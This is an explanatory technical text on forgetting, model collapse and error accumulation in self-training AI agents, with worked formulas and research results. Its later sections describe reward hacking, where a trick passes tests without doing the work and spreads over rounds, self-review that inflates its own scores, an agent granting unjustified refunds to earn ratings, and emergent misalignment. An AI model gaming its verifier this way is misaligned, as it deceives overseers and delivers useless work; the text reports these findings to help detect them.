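Each training step changes weights that older abilities also use, but the loss measures only how well the model does on the current examples. If those examples are all payments tasks, the loss is the same whether or not the model can still repair tests, so training does nothing to preserve that ability.

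A model with two weights shows the problem. It takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $w_1a + w_2b$. On the old task, the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 2. On the new task, the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 3. The model starts with both weights at 1, which solves the old task. Training on the new task alone raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because $b$ is zero. The model now solves the new task but outputs 4 on the old one. The weights 3 and −1 would solve both, so the model had enough capacity for both tasks.

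In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give a general formula for the damage. If the weights were at their best for the old tasks, a small step of size $\eta$ along the new task's gradient $g$ raises the old loss by about

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H g,$$

where $H$ describes how steeply the old loss rises in each direction. In the two-weight model, with half the squared error as the loss, raising $w_1$ by 2 increases the old loss by 2. Raising $w_1$ by 2 and lowering $w_2$ by 2 is a bigger change to the weights, but it does no damage at all. The direction of an update therefore matters as well as its size.

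Smaller training steps only partly prevent forgetting, because many small steps in a harmful direction add up to the same change as a few large ones. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that smaller steps reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but the model learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data.

### How small losses add up

A self-growing agent faces this risk in every round. If each round keeps 99% of an ability and the losses compound, about 37% of the ability ($0.99^{100}$) is left after 100 rounds. If each round keeps 95%, less than 1% is left. To keep 90% after 100 rounds, the agent can lose only about 0.1% per round. With weekly rounds, the firm would reach 100 in about two years. With a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, it would take three weeks.

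A test after each round could easily miss such losses. Losing 1% of an 80% success rate lowers it by 0.8 points, to 79.2%, which is less than the random error of about 1.3 points on a test of 1,000 tasks. The firm should therefore also compare each candidate with a checkpoint from many rounds earlier.

Losses may not compound this neatly, because a later round may happen to practise the weakened skill, or the damage may stop once the most fragile part is gone.

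### Replay and penalties

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data so that the loss also includes the old tasks. In the two-weight model, training on both tasks gives the weights 3 and −1.

In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) tested replay on models that learned one human language after another, with 100 billion tokens for each. Replay made learning more stable. Replaying a small share of old examples was a better use of computing time than making the model larger, but replaying a large share was a worse use. They also tested gradient alignment, which favours updates that help with both old and new examples, and found an efficient way to combine it with replay.

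Replay requires the firm to keep old data, including records that customers may later ask it to delete. The firm also probably has no access to the data the developer used to train the original model. As the stored data grows, each round replays only a small share of it. If each weekly round uses 1,500 new records and 167 old ones, the firm has 78,000 stored records after a year and replays about 0.2% of them per round. The firm should choose the records to replay by skill, including a few for every ability it must keep.

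A penalty needs no old examples during training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how important each weight was to earlier tasks and charges the model for moving it:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{i,\text{old}})^2.$$

$F_i$ is the importance of weight $i$, usually the average squared gradient on the old tasks, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The firm must store an old value and an importance for every trainable weight. A strong penalty also slows new learning.

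EWC also treats each weight separately, so it can penalize a harmless change more than a harmful one. In the two-weight model, both weights are equally important to the old task, so the penalty is twice as large for the harmless change (+2, −2) as for the harmful change (+2, 0).

Yu and colleagues added this kind of penalty to STaR, the loop that trains a model on its own correct reasoning. They trained two small models on anatomy, biochemistry and dentistry in turn. The penalty adds a setting to tune, but it raised final accuracy only slightly, by 0.8 to 1.2 points on the model with 0.6 billion weights and by 0.1 to 1.4 points on the one with 3 billion.

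### Adapters, merging and sparse updates

Another approach is to limit which weights can change. A small adapter such as LoRA does this, but while loaded it alters the model's calculations on every task. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) gives this as the reason LoRA doesn't solve interference.

Training a separate adapter for each skill keeps the agent from forgetting earlier ones, because training one adapter doesn't change the others. The firm must then choose the right adapter for each task, as Self-Direction's router does. A lesson stored in the payments adapter also won't help with invoices unless the agent loads that adapter for invoices too.

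Merging combines separately trained changes into one set of weights, so no router is needed. However, the changes can conflict. If one update raises a weight by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.2, their average is a rise of 0.05, which may suit neither task. Agent-Dice, a method that Wu, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested on agents that operate screens and use tools, first drops the conflicting parts of the updates, then emphasizes the parts that matter to several tasks. It adds little computation, but any merge that drops part of an update may lose some of what the model learned.

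Sparse updates change only a few weights for each new fact. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which a table of a million memory slots replaced part of one layer. Each token draws on only a small number of slots. Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, so changing every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting. The method therefore scores each slot by

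$$\text{share of current use} \times \log\frac{|B|+1}{n+1},$$

where $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference set and $n$ is how many of them used the slot. With 1,000 reference batches, a slot that appeared in all of them scores zero, while the logarithm for one that appeared in five is about 5.1. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots, 500 at a time in the main test.

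In one experiment, the model was trained on 1,000 trivia facts one after another and then tested on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA training and 11% after sparse training. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. The experiment put full fine-tuning and LoRA at a disadvantage because every batch contained paraphrases of a single fact. In a second experiment with more varied text, both learned much better but still forgot more than the sparse method.

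Most models have no memory slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* describes a way to add them to existing open models and reports less forgetting than with ordinary fine-tuning. The firm would have to alter its model to use this method, so replay and adapters are easier to start with.

### KL divergence and on-policy training

The damage also depends on how far training moves the model's behaviour. KL divergence measures this by comparing two sets of probabilities, $p$ and $q$, for the same choices:

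$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The divergence is large when $q$ gives low probability to choices that are common under $p$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose version 7 writes the ordinary database command 70% of the time and `migrate-safe` 30% of the time. If a candidate writes each one half the time, the divergence from version 7 to the candidate is 0.08 nats. If the candidate writes `migrate-safe` 90% of the time, the divergence is 1.03 nats. Swapping the two models in the second case gives 0.79 nats, because the divergence depends on their order.

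In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that this distance predicts forgetting. They trained many versions of a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested each on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores but weakened older abilities. Across the language models, KL divergence from the original model explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. They measured it only on the new task, so the firm could monitor it during training without a list of everything the model might forget.

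In a smaller, cleaner test, the researchers trained a simple network on pictures of digits and clothes, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so the network could answer correctly in many ways. KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on clothes, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. When the researchers chose the correct labels that kept KL lowest, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore comes from its tendency to find solutions close to the original model.

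Training on the model's own successes can change its behaviour less than training on demonstrations, because it starts from what the model already does. Suppose version 7 solves a task by method A 29.9% of the time and by method B 0.1% of the time, and fails otherwise. If training keeps the successes in their existing proportions, the new behaviour is 1.20 nats from the old, the smallest distance possible for behaviour that always succeeds. If a developer's demonstrations all used method B, copying them perfectly would move the model 6.91 nats. These figures use $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})$. The best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})$, though the two predicted almost equally well in the digit experiment.

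Chen and colleagues also found a large difference between the two kinds of training. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, in percentage points. "Gain" is the improvement on the trained task, and "drop" is the average loss on other tasks. A larger Llama model wrote the supervised examples.

| Trained task | Supervised gain | Supervised drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
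| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

They traced the difference to on-policy data. Removing GRPO's explicit KL penalty usually had little effect, and a simpler reinforcement learning method that doesn't compare attempts within a group learned less than GRPO but caused almost as little forgetting. However, they did not always find the link between KL and forgetting that *RL's Razor* reports. The firm can use KL as a warning sign, but it still has to test old abilities directly.

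These results also matter for rejection fine-tuning. A model trained only on examples it had produced before training began still forgot a lot. It forgot little or nothing when the current model wrote new examples before each pass through the data. The examples from version 7 become off-policy as soon as training changes the model, so the firm should train on each batch of attempts only once, then have the partly trained model make new ones.

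### Self-distillation from demonstrations

On-policy training normally needs a score, but sometimes the firm has only a demonstration, such as a developer's fix for a task the agent always fails. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses demonstrations for on-policy training.

1. The model attempts a task without seeing the demonstration. In this role it is the student.
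2. The same model then gets the task together with the demonstration. In this role it is the teacher. It doesn't write a new attempt, but calculates how likely it would be to choose each possible next token at every point in the student's attempt.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. After many such steps, the model should behave without the demonstration as it used to behave with it.

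For a task $x$ and a demonstration $c$, the training minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and the teacher's probabilities stay fixed during each step.

SDFT is also a form of reinforcement learning with a hidden reward. Suppose training maximizes a reward $r$ while charging the model $\beta$ for each nat it moves from its current behaviour $\pi_k$. The best new behaviour is then

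$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_k(y \mid x)\,e^{r(y,x)/\beta}.$$

Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\,(\log \pi^* - \log \pi_k)$ plus a constant. Nobody knows $\pi^*$, but the model with a demonstration in its context may be a good substitute. The reward for a response then becomes, up to scale,

$$r(y,x,c) = \log \pi(y \mid x,c) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x).$$

A response gets a high reward if the demonstration makes it more likely. Maximizing this reward on the student's own attempts gives the same updates, on average, as minimizing the KL divergence above.

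The reward can also be split by token. If the student gives `migrate-safe` a 20% chance and the teacher gives it 90%, the reward for that token is log(0.9/0.2), or +1.50. If the student gives the ordinary command a 70% chance and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is −2.64. GRPO would give every token in the attempt the same value.

The argument depends on the teacher being good and close to the original model, so Shenfeld and colleagues checked this on a tool-use benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B chose the right tool call 42% of the time without demonstrations and 100% of the time with them. It could have copied the answer, but the researchers read 50 of its explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the original model, about half the distance of a model trained on the demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning (1.26 nats).

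The researchers then trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical questions in sequence. With SDFT, the model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with supervised fine-tuning, its performance on a skill fell soon after training moved to the next. They report that SDFT still causes some forgetting, and three skills are too few to show what happens after 100 rounds.

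A separate experiment tested the model on new knowledge. The researchers collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model could not have read in its original training, and generated questions about them. Answering the indirect questions, such as which countries required international aid that year, required new facts that the questions did not name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

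| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 |
| Training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 98 |
| The right article in the context | 91 | 100 |

This result looks much better than SDFT's earlier one on changed Wikipedia facts, which it failed to learn. The disasters were new events that didn't contradict anything the model had learned, and the earlier test had very few training steps. SDFT may be good at adding facts but poor at replacing them.

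SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and takes about four times as long, because the student must write an attempt for each example. It also needs a model that learns well from demonstrations in its context. On science questions, SDFT did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but did better by four points with a 7-billion-weight model and by seven points with a 14-billion-weight model. It worked poorly for large changes in how a model writes, such as teaching step-by-step reasoning to a model that didn't already do it.

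Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, explain mathematically why self-distillation causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They treat reasoning as a path with many easy steps and a few hard ones, and give the teacher a hint that lists only the hard steps. Self-distillation then changes only the weights for the hard steps, while supervised fine-tuning changes the weights for every step on the demonstrated path, including easy steps that other tasks need. The result assumes that the original model already handles the easy steps and sometimes takes each hard one. The setup is also simplified, since real models don't store each step separately and a full demonstration contains much more than the hard steps.

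The method also leaves open how closely the student should follow the teacher. Ordinary SDFT trains the student to match the teacher's behaviour fully, while *iSDFT* (2026) proposes limiting the teacher's influence so that the student changes less at each step.

### Learning from error messages

Self-distillation can also use feedback on a failed attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) describes self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which the teacher is given an error message, a failed test or a successful attempt at the same task. The teacher then recalculates the probability of each token in the student's attempt. After Monday's first payments failure, a test log that shows which command was wrong could lead the teacher to lower the probability of that command and leave the probabilities of most other tokens unchanged.

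On a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO brought Qwen3-8B to 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. When every attempt at a problem fails, SDPO can still learn if the error messages are useful, whereas GRPO learns nothing. On tasks where the only feedback was a score, SDPO used successful attempts as examples for the failed ones and averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO scored higher on some tasks.

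The extra computing time is small, because calculating probabilities for an existing attempt is much faster than writing a new one. If the teacher changes as quickly as the student, training can become unstable, so Hübotter and colleagues move the teacher's weights slowly toward the student's.

### Where self-distillation harms reasoning

Some models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and self-distillation can damage this ability. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models on mathematics problems, giving the teacher full solutions as extra information. All five then did worse on competition problems.

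| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

The teacher is given the solution, so it has little need to stop and reconsider. When Qwen3-4B was given the full solution, the share of points at which it had several plausible ways to continue fell from about 8.3% to 3.5%. The teacher gives low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe", and training makes the student use them less. But the student isn't given the solution, so it needs to stop and reconsider to find its mistakes.

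The 4,096-token limit on training attempts is unlikely to be the only reason the models stopped reasoning at length. In a control experiment under the same limit, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when a larger model taught it without seeing the solution, but fell to 35.0% when the larger model saw the solution.

The damage was greatest when the models could use more than 30,000 tokens for reasoning. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models often did as well as before or better, so testing only at these limits could hide the problem. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm. Turning off Qwen3-4B's long reasoning during training kept its accuracy at 59.0%, even though it reasoned at length in the test.

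Shenfeld and colleagues got a better result with a reasoning model. On medical questions, SDFT raised the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think from 31.2% to 43.7%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 23.5%. Their demonstrations contained answers without reasoning, which fits the finding that less detailed hints are safer. For an agent that reasons at length, the firm should start with short hints, such as the name of the right command, and test the result on long tasks.

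### Comparing the remedies on a robot model

*Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these remedies on a 7-billion-weight model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The model learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning with a LoRA adapter, without returning to earlier tasks. The table shows results for one group of tasks, on which the model started with a success rate of about 57%. Forgetting is the average fall in success rate on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

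| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, one task after another | 81.2% | 0.3 | None added |
| EWC penalty | 66.1% | 0.7 | Slower learning |
| Replay of demonstrations | 80.2% | 0.6 | Stored data |
| Separate modules | 79.6% | 0.0 | No help between tasks |
| Merging old and new weights | 66.0% | 2.9 | Weaker new skills |
| All tasks together | 85.8% | – | Access to every task at once |

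Plain training matched or beat every special method. It also raised the success rate on tasks the model had never trained on from 51.5% to 57.1%. There was little forgetting in a longer sequence of 30 tasks too.

They then removed parts of the recipe. Forgetting rose to 78.7 points when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. When they kept reinforcement learning but removed LoRA, forgetting was 40.9 points and final success fell to 7.3%. A network with only 12 million weights also lost most of its ability. On-policy data alone was therefore not enough here, although Chen and colleagues found that it prevented most forgetting in language models.

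LoRA may reduce forgetting because it spreads changes more evenly across layers. Full fine-tuning changed some layers much more than others, while a very large LoRA adapter made more even changes that were about as complex on average, and caused only 0.6 points of forgetting. A small adapter was also large enough for what the model had to learn, because a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information per attempt, and 50,000 attempts provide little compared with the roughly 100 million weights in the adapter. Documents contain far more information per example, so the firm may need a larger adapter for its manuals.

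The robot tasks resembled one another more than the firm's work does, and each came with an instruction that identified it. Still, the firm should try plain on-policy training with LoRA before adding a penalty or a merging method. It should also use a small amount of replay for skills that the new tasks don't exercise.

### Forgetting outside the weights

An agent can also lose abilities when its weights haven't changed. Yu and colleagues let an optimizer repeatedly rewrite an agent's program to improve it on complex customer-service tasks. The optimizer kept adding checks, and some of them rejected good actions on simple tasks. The final agent completed 41.8% of the simple tasks. When the optimizer also had a description of the original agent's successful behaviour, the final agent completed 52.8% of them and did better on complex tasks too.

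They found a similar problem in a skill library of limited size, where new skills for number theory pushed out older ones for geometry. When the firm's agent gets worse, the firm should therefore test the new weights with the old program and notes, and the old weights with the new program and notes, before concluding that the training caused the decline.

### Losing the ability to learn

A model can keep its old abilities and still become slower to learn new ones. This is called loss of plasticity, and replay doesn't necessarily prevent it.

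Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in a repeating cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese for a fixed number of tokens to measure how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy. Learning other languages helped with Vietnamese at first, especially in the larger models, but every model eventually started to learn it more slowly.

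Larger models lasted longer. The researchers estimated that the decline begins after

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where $P$ is the number of weights, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary. For a model with a billion weights this gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That is a long way beyond the largest model they tested, but it agrees roughly with earlier research in which models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens.

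If the firm trains on 1,500 records a week, each 100,000 tokens long, it would take about 230 years to reach 1.8 trillion tokens. But the model's original training counts too, since three of the models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together. A small open model may therefore have passed that total before the firm downloads it.

The cause is still unclear. During training, the weights often grew, some units became nearly inactive, and some attention heads (the parts that select relevant earlier text) focused on almost everything or almost nothing. None of these changes matched the decline in every model. Possible remedies include limiting weight growth and resetting inactive units, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not test them.

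The firm can copy their test on a small scale. It should keep one unfamiliar skill out of regular training, train a copy of every tenth version on that skill with the same data and settings each time, and then discard the copy. If later versions learn the skill more slowly, the firm can retrain from an earlier checkpoint using its saved records.

### What to try first

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
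|---|---|---|
| Old tasks fail right after an update | New training overwrote shared weights | Restore the last checkpoint, add some old examples and train on fresh attempts |
| Every update passes its test, but the agent is much worse than it was 20 rounds ago | Small losses have compounded | Retrain an earlier checkpoint on the combined data |
| Old tasks are fine, but the agent barely learns the new one | The penalty is too strong or the adapter too small | Weaken the penalty or enlarge the adapter |
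| A reserved skill takes longer to learn in each later version | Loss of plasticity | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Reasoning gets shorter and long, hard tasks fail | The teacher saw full solutions | Give it only short hints or final answers |
| Answers begin "Based on the text" when there is no text | The student copied the teacher's wording | Leave the first few tokens out of the loss |
| A skill works with one adapter and fails with another | The agent loaded the wrong adapter | Correct the rule that chooses adapters |
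| Old tasks fail although the weights are the same | A change to the notes, skills or program | Restore the earlier notes and program |

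## Whether gains or errors accumulate over many rounds

Each version's work trains the next, so an improvement in one round can give the next round better data. If the agent's success rate on some type of task rises from 5% to 20%, the same number of attempts produces four times as many good examples. With the example verifier described earlier, the share of accepted work that is wrong also falls, from 67% to 30%. Faults can spread in the same way. If version 8 learns a trick that gets wrong work past the tests, version 9 will have more examples of it to copy.

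### Whether gains build on one another

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi tested whether an agent that has improved once can improve again. They used 22 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and an agent built on GPT-5.5. Three optimizers changed the prompts or the program around the model, whose weights stayed fixed.

1. Each optimizer had 200 trial runs to improve the agent on 12 tasks.
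2. The researchers tested the improved agent on those 12 tasks and on ten new ones.
3. Each optimizer had another 200 runs to improve its agent on all 22 tasks.
4. The researchers tested the agent on all 22 again.

The agents attempted each task twice in every test. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed.

| Optimizer | 12 tasks, after round one | 22 tasks, after round one | 22 tasks, after round two |
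|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| GEPA | 70.8 | 54.5 | 72.7 |
| Meta Harness | 66.6 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2 | 72.7 | 77.3 |

GEPA expanded the agent's prompt from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and 195 in the second, mostly with lessons about particular tasks. These lessons didn't carry over to new tasks, where the scores imply that GEPA's agent passed 7 of 20 attempts, compared with 10 for the original agent. Meta Harness made general repairs to the program, such as detecting more reliably when a command had finished, and its agent passed 14 of 20. But its second round made the agent worse. RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do, and it had the highest score in every column.

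RELAI-VCL's second round is weak evidence that gains compound. It raised the result from 32 to 34 passes out of 44, which could easily be chance. The last test also contained no new tasks, so it doesn't show whether the second round's changes would carry over to them. The experiment gives better evidence that a gain on practised tasks can hide a loss elsewhere. Wang and colleagues work at RELAI, which developed the method.

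It also does not establish what happens when the weights change. The firm can copy the order of the tests by trying each version on new tasks before training on them. The rule against breaking old tasks is harder to copy. An optimizer can reject one edit to a program and keep the others, but a training run blends the effects of 1,500 records, so the firm would have to reject the whole candidate, remove some records and train again.

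The phone agent UI-Voyager and KARL's search agent both improved over three rounds of training, but that is too few to show whether such gains continue.

### A narrowing range of outputs

When a model trains on its own output, rare outputs can disappear. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 uses a particular valid method to repair a test. A random set of 1,500 attempts has a 22% chance of containing no example of that method, and a model trained on that set may stop using it.

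*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the result of many such losses "model collapse". A model loses rare cases in early collapse, and by late collapse its outputs vary little and no longer resemble the original data.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text and had it write a continuation for every passage. They trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process for nine generations. The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34, where a higher score means a model is more uncertain about real text. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later rounds included no real text. When each round also included a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

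The firm doesn't train on everything its agent writes, but selecting successful attempts can also reduce variety. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, describe the effect of selection with a formula. Write $p_t(c)$ for the share of attempts in round $t$ that use method $c$, and $r(c)$ for the chance that the verifier accepts such an attempt. If the next version copies the accepted attempts exactly, then

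$$p_{t+1}(c) = \frac{p_t(c)\,r(c)}{\sum_{c'} p_t(c')\,r(c')}.$$

Suppose the agent uses two repair methods equally often, and one passes 80% of the time and the other 60%. The weaker method's share falls to 43% after one round, 5% after ten and 0.3% after twenty. This raises the pass rate, but it will cause trouble if only the weaker method can repair some old part of the firm's code.

Researchers disagree about how much real data prevents collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) answered the early warnings by showing that collapse did not occur when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it. But *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a later proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from generalizing any better. Both results can be true because a model's error can stop growing without shrinking. *Preventing Model Collapse* (September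 2026) treated it as established that enough human data prevents collapse, but warned that a small, fixed share may not be enough. The 10% that worked for Shumailov and colleagues is therefore not a safe rule for every model.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the same loop occurs when someone starts with a model trained on real data and repeatedly fine-tunes it on generated data, as the firm would. However, the firm's test results contain information that did not come from the model, so proofs about unfiltered text don't apply directly. The firm should still keep its developers' patches and add new ones each round, because these may contain methods the agent has stopped using.

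Restarting training from an earlier model may also help. *SIGMA* (2026) compared restarting from the same base model in every generation with continuing from the previous generation's weights. Restarting prevents changes to the weights from accumulating, although the synthetic data still changes. When training continued from the previous weights, unlikely wordings and meanings began to disappear before the text looked repetitive.

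Reading a few outputs is therefore a poor way to detect the problem. A better early sign is that the agent succeeds more often on single attempts but is less likely to solve a task at least once in many attempts. The firm could give every version the same 100 tasks, allow 16 attempts at each, and count the different working solutions each version finds.

### Growing exploitation of the verifier

The formula for selection also applies to tricks that fool the verifier. The verifier's errors can spoil much of the training data in a single round, and further rounds can make a very rare trick the agent's normal behaviour.

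Suppose 60% of honest attempts pass the tests, and all of those are correct. One attempt in 1,000 uses a trick that always passes but never does the task. If the honest pass rate stays at 60% on new tasks, and each new version uses the trick as often as it appeared among the accepted attempts, the trick spreads as follows.

| Round | Attempts using the trick | Attempts that pass | Attempts that are correct |
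|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 60.5% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 14.2% | 65.7% | 51.5% |
| 15 | 68.0% | 87.2% | 19.2% |
| 20 | 96.5% | 98.6% | 2.1% |

The firm would notice almost nothing for the first five rounds. By round 15, its dashboard would show a large improvement even though most of the agent's work was useless. Real training also improves honest work, which would slow the trick's spread, but the trick keeps an advantage as long as it passes more often than honest work does.

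Song and colleagues found a similar pattern when models reviewed their own code. In each round, a model wrote a pool of programs, the researchers selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection. The main experiments used SantaCoder, a code model with 1.1 billion weights. Some runs had no review, some used fixed checks such as whether the code compiled, and some let the model judge its own work.

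Every version of the process left the models worse at programming than at the start. The fixed checks kept the code runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. Self-review often looked good in early rounds but later stopped filtering out bad code. In the clearest case, the model gave its programs higher and higher acceptance scores while fewer of them were correct. If the model accepts everything it writes, $r(c)$ in the formula is 1 for every method, so selection by review has no effect.

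The firm's agent won't necessarily decline too. The fixed checks in these results were much weaker than a good test suite, since code can compile and still do the wrong thing. Even so, the firm shouldn't let the agent, or a reviewer retrained on the agent's work, decide alone what enters the training data.

Exploitation can also begin suddenly. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that had fixed weights and a memory of past interactions. Its behaviour stayed stable until about round 60, when it became much less safe. Shortly before this, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The cause is fairly clear from the logs, but the size of the change is uncertain because each check used only ten test requests.

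They also gave seven leading models invented records of past work in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had earned good scores before but harmed the user or the business. None of the models did so without the records.

Cursor has also had trouble with reward exploits in its own training. The early sign of an exploit is a growing gap between the score used for training and a separate measure of quality. At the firm, that measure could be the share of patches that developers still keep a month later. If the pass rate rises for several rounds and this share doesn't, engineers should read the newest passing patches before training on more of them.

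### Lessons applied too widely

A lesson that is correct for the tasks it came from can also cause errors on other tasks. After Monday's payments task, the agent might write "use `migrate-safe` for database changes". That rule would help with the next payments task but fail on an analytics database that needs the ordinary command.

In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), Tang, Gao and colleagues studied agents that write such lessons into a text memory. They tested lessons on the original task, on related tasks, on tasks that only looked related, and on tasks the agent could already do. Many lessons helped with related tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked related, and broad lessons with no stated conditions did the most harm. As the agent added more lessons, the errors accumulated, especially when it chose lessons only because they had helped with the original task. Adding a condition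 could often fix a harmful lesson without losing its benefit.

They built a system that tests lessons before saving them.

1. The agent writes a lesson that states when it applies, what to do differently, what result to expect and how to check it.
2. The system temporarily adds the lesson and runs 8 tasks it should help with, 16 designed to expose overuse, and 16 that the agent could already do.
3. It saves the lesson if scores on the first group rise by at least 3 points, no more than 5% of the overuse tests fail, and the average damage to old tasks is at most 1 point.
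4. If a useful lesson fails only in a recognizable kind of case, the system narrows its condition once and repeats the tests. It discards lessons that still fail.

In one run, the system saved 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had passed the usefulness test. These rejected lessons failed 22.8% of the overuse tests on average, compared with 1.3% for the saved lessons, so the usefulness test alone was a poor way to choose which lessons to save.

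With the full system, 3.6% of saved lessons later proved harmful. The figure rose to 10.6% without the overuse tests, and to 9.4% when a language model, rather than a program, judged the results. These differences matter more as lessons accumulate. If harmful lessons occur independently, an agent with 20 saved lessons has a 52% chance of having at least one harmful one at the 3.6% rate, and an 89% chance at the 10.6% rate.

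A lesson can also pass the tests even if its true failure rate is well above the 5% limit. One failure in the 16 overuse tests is 6.25%, so a lesson must pass all 16. A lesson that fails 17% of the time would still pass them all about once in 20 tries. The system therefore keeps checking lessons after saving them and stops using those that repeatedly cause failures.

Tang and colleagues tested only text memories with frozen models. Weights have no editable line stating when a lesson applies, so the firm has to teach the condition with examples. For every few payments tasks in the training data, it could include a similar task on another database where the ordinary command is correct. It should set aside other near misses like these for testing. If failures on them rise while the agent still does well on payments, that is an early sign that it is applying the lesson too broadly.

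### Changes in safety behaviour and goals

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that later updates can overwrite this safety training because nothing separates it from the model's other abilities.

One round of fine-tuning can be enough to weaken a model's safety behaviour. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues in 2023 and Fraser and colleagues in 2025 showing that this can happen even when the training data is harmless. Shao and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. The firm could accidentally run a weaker version of this experiment by training on patches that pass every test but contain security holes.

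Removing visibly bad examples may not solve the problem. In a podcast introduction, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes research in which a model that preferred a particular animal generated numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers partly acquired the preference. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model. This is always the case for a self-growing agent, since each version trains on data from its predecessor.

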